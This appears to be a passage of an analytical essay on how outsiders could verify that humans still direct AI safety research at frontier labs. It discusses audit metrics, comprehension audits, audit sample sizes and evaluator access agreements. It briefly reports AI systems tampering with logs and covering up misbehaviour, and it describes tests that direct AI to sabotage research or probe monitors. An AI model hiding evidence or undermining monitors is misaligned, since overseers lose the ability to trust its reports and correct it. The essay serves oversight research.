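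The group suggests that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and that the cap on risk could be relaxed if China accelerated. These exceptions resemble the clauses that let labs weaken their safeguards when a rival goes first, and they have the same flaw, since human direction would lapse when the pressure was greatest. But a government with intelligence agencies would judge whether the rival was really ahead, which is better than each lab deciding for itself.

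AI Futures Project also hopes China would adopt similar rules, because China wants safe AI too. Otherwise, American experience with regulation could help if the two countries later made a deal. AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A permanent requirement for human direction would therefore work only if China took part or the requirement slowed development very little.

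In September, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel helps after something has gone wrong, but IFP also wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and wants the two sides to prepare to check that each follows them.

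Checking compliance is much harder between countries than within one. An American regulator can send auditors into an American lab, but China and the United States would first have to agree on who the auditors were and what they could see. AI Futures Project thinks an agreement would need hardware to monitor data centers, such as network taps, and a way to find computers a country had hidden. IFP proposes testing such methods by building a data center designed to be fully verifiable. These tools could reveal whether a data center was training a model, but not whether a person understood the safety research behind it.

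A long agreement could also be dangerous if it collapsed. If countries had kept building computers but used few of them for capabilities research, the collapse would free the rest for that research, and AI might then advance extremely fast.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit how much compute anyone can use to train a model, and track AI chips to enforce the limit. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, whether people or AI carried it out. These rules wouldn't rely on inspections of how each lab makes decisions. Labs couldn't gain an advantage by automating banned research, so they would have little reason to remove people from the safety research that remained. Officials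 would still have to decide which safety research to allow, because some alignment experiments also make models more capable.

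## Can outsiders check that humans are really in charge?

An agreement or a law that keeps humans in charge needs an outsider to check compliance. The outsider has to find out what people understood when they approved an experiment, and whether they could have refused. A record of who approved what is not enough, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether the person spent a day on the experiment or ten seconds.

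Labs don't necessarily claim that their staff understand everything they approve. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted a list of the steps companies go through as they adopt AI and put Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, development is automated and people intervene only when something looks wrong. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents. Neither step requires documentation that a person could understand.

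Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anybody could confirm or refute. "Humans are in charge of our safety research" is too vague to confirm or refute. If a lab made a narrower claim, outsiders would at least know what to look for. For example, it could claim that before each large training run, a named employee can explain, without help from AI, every safety finding the run relies on.

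### What an outsider can see

Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics for automated research, and several of them could help an outsider look for human direction. Bodkin and colleagues add measures of how closely people review the work. Each kind of evidence can mislead:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing power | How much research runs through AI agents | Five people can direct a thousand agents well, or ten agents badly |
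| Research logs | Who approved each step, and when | A careless approval looks like a careful one |
| Researchers' time | Hours that people spend on review | They may spend those hours reading an AI's summary |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without asking | People may grant every request |
| Review rates | The share of work that a person looked at | One click can count as a review |
| Interviews and surveys | What people believe they understand | Staff may be overconfident or protect their employer |

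Agents may also be able to tamper with their own logs. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants labs to protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as any critical security system.

Permission lists are probably the hardest of these to fake, since an auditor can tell an agent to try something it isn't permitted to do and see whether the system stops it. If no agent can start a large training run without a person's credentials, someone could have prevented any such run. This shows that people had control over the runs, but not that they understood them.

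They also want labs to track how often AI makes or shapes high-stakes decisions. They consider this one of the easiest places for a company to start, along with permission lists and researchers' time. It is also the metric most closely tied to who is in charge, but the lab has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes and could leave out awkward ones to look good. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which one of 25 researchers made a similar complaint, that red lines for automated research have less to do with the danger as they become more concrete.

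A lab can review the errors it has discovered in its research, find out which human or automated reviews missed them, and record how long each one went unnoticed. Chan and colleagues call this an oversight effectiveness retrospective, and expect it to take more effort than the other oversight metrics they recommend to companies. The effort is worthwhile because the retrospective measures whether oversight worked, not just whether it took place. But the results arrive late, and they leave out errors that nobody ever finds, so a lab whose staff understood very little might have an excellent record.

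Testers can get an answer sooner by causing the error themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest directing an AI system to sabotage research to see whether the lab's oversight catches it. METR has done related work on automated monitors. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found more vulnerabilities at OpenAI in another three-week exercise, published in October.

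A lab could test its human reviewers in much the same way, by slipping deliberately flawed safety experiments into the work they review. If they approved 16 of 20 planted flaws, their other approvals would be weak evidence that the research was sound. Realistic flaws are hard to create, though, and the test can't include flaws that nobody has thought of, which may be the most dangerous.

None of these metrics works well alone, and Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. They would be seriously concerned if AI made more high-stakes decisions while researchers found more defects in its work. They also recommend that labs share sensitive figures only with auditors or selected officials, or that governments collect the figures confidentially and publish industry totals. Those totals would protect trade secrets, but they wouldn't reveal whether a particular lab had removed its people.

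### The same reviewers with more code

Outsiders have more data on review rates than on any other measure, but it comes from open-source projects and not from inside frontier labs. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes, in AI projects run by 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. In the table, comments per line in early 2024 are set to 100.

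| Human review | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pull requests without detected AI that another person reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
| Pull requests from accounts that submit in bulk that another person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Comments per line, no AI detected | 100 | 46 |
| Comments per line, AI detected | 100 | 36 |

People still reviewed four in five ordinary pull requests, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. An outsider who looked only at the first row would conclude that nothing had changed.

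Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, to 2.8 times its old level. If comments per line fell to 46% of their old level, total comments per contributor rose by about 30%. This estimate is rough, since it multiplies a median by an average, but it is consistent with reviewers having about as much attention as before and nearly three times as much code to review.

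There are more innocent explanations. AI may write longer code that needs fewer comments per line, or reviewers may ask an agent their questions instead of posting them. The fall for bulk accounts is also smaller, to about 40%, among projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the results suggest reduced attention. They would use such figures to decide where to look more closely, because neither a falling nor a steady review rate proves whether anyone understands the work.

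### An oral examination

They propose a closer check called a comprehension audit. The auditors examine a "contribution", a piece of research that changes the lab's products or beliefs and can contain hundreds of agent runs. A finding that a model isn't deceptive would qualify even if it produced no code, because it changes what the lab believes. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

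An audit goes roughly like this:

1. Auditors with long-term access learn the lab's methods and follow its plans, code and experiments.
2. They select contributions, some at random and some because the metrics look worrying, and study them without telling the people responsible.
3. They give the team short notice of a meeting, so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.
4. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed.
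5. They grade the team's understanding and write a report.
6. The lab fixes any problem they found, or appeals.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence. People may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They also have to say if they learned something after approving the work, because the audit is about what they understood at the time. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody responsible understands each important part. If the expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining team about two months to recover that understanding.

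| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could answer adequately on every part the auditors examined | None |
| Conditional pass | The team had a gap in a less important area | The lab must close it by a deadline |
| Failure | The team had one critical gap, or weak understanding of a central part | The lab pauses the release of every system that depends on the work |
| Unable to assess | The team didn't hold the meeting in time | The same pause, until the meeting happens |

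The pause covers internal use as well as public release, so it could stop a lab from using a model in research that rests on a finding nobody understands. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the lab has to withdraw releases that the team's work affected. A team that disagrees can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force while the board decides. The board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a second meeting would give the team time to study.

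Audits might also improve unaudited work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Failing an audit would not count against anyone in a performance review, so that people stay honest about what they don't know.

For safety research, though, this standard seems backwards. Bodkin and colleagues want deep understanding of a contribution's design, code and process, but only "familiarity" with its findings and the analysis of results. That may be enough when people can confirm a result with a stopwatch, but a lab that tests a model for deception acts on its interpretation of the results. A team could explain every line of its code and still wrongly conclude that a model has no hidden aims.

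The audit also doesn't require people to explain why a model behaves as it does, which is fair, since often nobody can. But auditors of safety research could ask what else might explain a result and what evidence would have changed the team's mind. A team that had only read an agent's summary would probably struggle to answer either question.

### Why seventeen audits

Auditors can't examine everything, so they have to know how many audits are enough. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail. A randomly chosen audit then has a 1 − *f* chance of ending without a failure, and *n* independent audits all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least *p* of finding one failure, the auditors need

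(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *p*

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *f*) is negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

rounded up to a whole number. For a 25% failure rate and 99% detection this comes to 16.008, so 16 audits just miss and the auditors need 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these values:

| Failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
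| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore be good at exposing a lab whose staff no longer understand much of its research, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed them to do. They are much worse at finding rare failures. If staff fail to understand 10% of contributions, 17 audits will miss every failure about 17% of the time, and if the failure rate is 5%, they will miss every one about 42% of the time.

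Random sampling is also a poor way to protect against a single mistaken safety finding. A lab that relies on ten findings when it decides to train a new model could have auditors examine all ten and sample everything else.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but in a real lab they probably cluster. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of theirs. If the auditors spread 17 audits across only four randomly chosen teams, they have a 68% chance of including a team that doesn't understand its work, well short of 99%. Auditing one contribution from each of 17 teams would restore most of the protection.

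It also assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail, but some teams will rehearse. If auditors notice only 60% of real failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17. Short notice and follow-up questions should make rehearsal harder, but nobody knows by how much, because there is no known trial of a comprehension audit inside a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding consequences and admit that their grading rules are immature.

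If four people attended each meeting, 17 meetings would take about 100 hours of staff time a quarter, which is little for a lab with hundreds of researchers. Finding auditors would be harder. They have to be as expert as the people they question, and understand each contribution well enough to recognise a bad answer. Few people can do this, and most of those who can probably have offers from the labs. The auditors may also be tempted to let AI do their reading, so someone would need to check their work too. Bodkin and colleagues would have the review board do this.

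### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Labs have begun to give outsiders the access that such audits would need. Bot Mutiny reported that METR studied research speed at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and holding about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

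According to the list thezvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys, spending on agents, records of which employees contributed to which advances, and internal documents about research that AI did autonomously. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

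Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish defended removing most of the key evidence, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check.

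Someone who wants AI development to slow down has good reason to hesitate before publishing instructions for speeding it up. But the same reason would apply to much of the evidence about who directs research, since a description of how people and agents divide the work would also help a rival.

Access was still useful. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

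The study is weaker evidence of human direction than it first seems. METR wrote that it was "told" that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. It could compare what staff said with documents, so it wasn't relying only on their word. But it asked how fast Anthropic was progressing, how much of the speed came from AI and what might limit it. It did not set out to test whether the people directing safety research understood the results.

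METR's newer arrangement gives it a better chance to find out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, and compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

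The publication terms are better too. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly criticise those redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed hard bargaining, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, CNA reported.

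Bank inspectors work for a regulator, and a bank can't make them leave. METR has no such legal position, so it needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, because donations pay for its work, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro. With Anthropic's arrangements, that makes the following set of outside assessments:

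| Assessor and lab | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | The speed of AI research | Whatever Anthropic did not redact |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
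| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Reports are due |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Reports are due |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after pre-training | Reports are due |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, for debugging and alignment | Its discoveries, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

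Anthropic promised not to veto findings, but ITPro's account of the OpenAI agreements mentions no similar promise. The reports will be the best evidence of how free the assessors were.

None of these assessments checks whether humans direct safety research. Transluce's work comes closest. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in an alignment test that OpenAI's staff trusted, that would suggest the staff understood the test less well than they thought. But people also miss flaws in work they understand well, and an unsupervised agent could have produced a good test.

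The assessors already have almost enough access for a comprehension audit, since they can read the code and speak to the people responsible for it. They would also need the right to question those people at short notice and grade their answers, and the lab would have to agree in advance what happens after a failure. At Anthropic, assessors are not allowed to see model architecture, so they couldn't audit some capabilities research, but they could probably still audit much of the safety research.

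### Assurance levels

Existing standards for auditors wouldn't fill this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the standard covers whether a company has management processes, not what its staff understand. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, but it doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the people.

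Brundage and colleagues (2026) go further with a scale of assurance levels, summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, that runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors get deep access for months at a time to examine the company's governance, risk management and systems. They can also interview staff to learn how processes work in practice. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic was long enough to resemble an AAL-2 audit, but it had a narrower subject.

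A higher level should give the public more reason to believe an auditor's conclusion, but the auditor may still have asked the wrong question. Bodkin and colleagues know of no scheme, including this one, that audits the understanding of the people involved. They think AAL-2 would provide enough access and time for comprehension audits, so a lab could add them to an AAL-2 engagement without waiting for AAL-4.

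Regulators in some other fields already examine people as well as machines. Nuclear reactor operators and pilots, for example, have to pass examinations. But the designers of reactors and aircraft understand how they work, so an examiner can ask a reactor operator what happens when a pump fails and know whether the answer is right. An examiner may not know enough to judge a safety researcher's explanation of why a model stopped lying.

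### What employees know

Employees can see things that logs don't record, such as a colleague approving twenty experiments in the ten minutes before lunch. Some talk openly about what they see. OpenAI researchers say that people no longer read the code, and an Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's own report on automation, described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

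Whistleblowing is a weaker check on whether humans direct research than on most misconduct. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but an employee would have to guess whether a single experiment that nobody read counts as one. The protection would be more useful if a law required people to understand safety findings, because an employee could then report a definite breach. Reporting may also require employees to admit that they approved work without reading it.

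Automation also leaves fewer people who could speak up. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could concentrate decisions about dangerous capabilities in the hands of a few people, with little to check them. If a lab went from a thousand researchers to twenty, an outsider would have twenty possible sources, all close to the leadership.

In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview employees privately, CNA reported. An employee who answers an evaluator's question in private doesn't have to decide to become a whistleblower, and the evaluator can compare several employees' answers with the logs. If they all describe the same careless routine, a personal grudge is unlikely to be the explanation.

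### What rivals could verify from a distance

Competitors and foreign governments won't have people working inside a lab, but they may still be able to learn something from its computers, because frontier research takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide. Chan and colleagues think independent researchers could already use public sources to estimate how a lab divides its compute and how many researchers it employs.

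Outsiders could verify a gate much more easily than they could verify understanding. Suppose labs agreed not to start any training run above a certain size until an auditor had certified that people understood the safety evidence. To check compliance, a rival would need to know when the certificate was issued and when the run began, and neither date reveals how the model works. Confirming when the run began would require some monitoring equipment at the data center. A small run could also escape notice, and a lab might split a large one across several sites.

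Outsiders can also use compute figures to estimate the most attention people could be giving to agents' work. If 2,000 people (an invented number) each spent eight hours a day supervising the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, each hour of agent work would get at most 80 seconds of human attention. People could still be in charge, since most of an agent's work may not need human review. But if the figure fell to two seconds, the lab would need to explain how people were still directing the work. This kind of monitoring is better at casting doubt on a lab's claim that humans are in charge than at confirming it.

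A lab won't show its logs to a rival, but it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the lab later altered an entry, an auditor shown the log would find that it no longer matched the code. This would prevent a lab from inventing careful reviews after an accident, but not from recording a careless review as a careful one on the day.

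Rivals could learn how well the people at each lab understand its safety research only through an assessor they all trusted, who would tell them each lab's grade and nothing else. The grade would show how much oversight a lab keeps without revealing how capable its models are, since knowing that can make a race more dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. It was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

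An assessor that holds secrets from four labs is also a tempting target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a lab could still cite such incidents as a reason to share less.

A host government could also easily rig a foreign inspector's oral examination of researchers if it chose who attended. The inspector might meet only the few who still understood the work.

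### Whose judgment was it?

How much anybody can verify depends on which claim a lab makes:

| Claim | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| A named person approved every large training run | Yes, today, with access to logs |
| Agents can't approve their own results | Yes, today, by testing permissions |
| The people responsible understood the evidence | Probably, if comprehension audits work in practice |
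| Reviewers would notice a serious flaw | Partly, by planting flaws that somebody can invent |
| A foreign lab waited for approval before training | Only with new monitoring equipment and inspectors both sides accept |
| People reached their own judgment | Perhaps never |

The last claim is difficult to verify because someone can understand an argument without having checked it. Suppose an agent runs a safety experiment, misreads the result and writes a clear explanation. A conscientious researcher studies the explanation until it makes sense, approves the finding and answers all of the auditors' questions well, but has accepted the agent's mistake.

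A lab could reduce this problem by having people record their own reading of the raw results before they see the agent's. An auditor could then count how often the readings differed, and how often the person switched to the agent's. If people often disagreed with the agent and sometimes turned out to be right, that would be good evidence that they were using their own judgment. If they always agreed, an outsider couldn't tell whether the agent was reliable or the people had stopped thinking for themselves.
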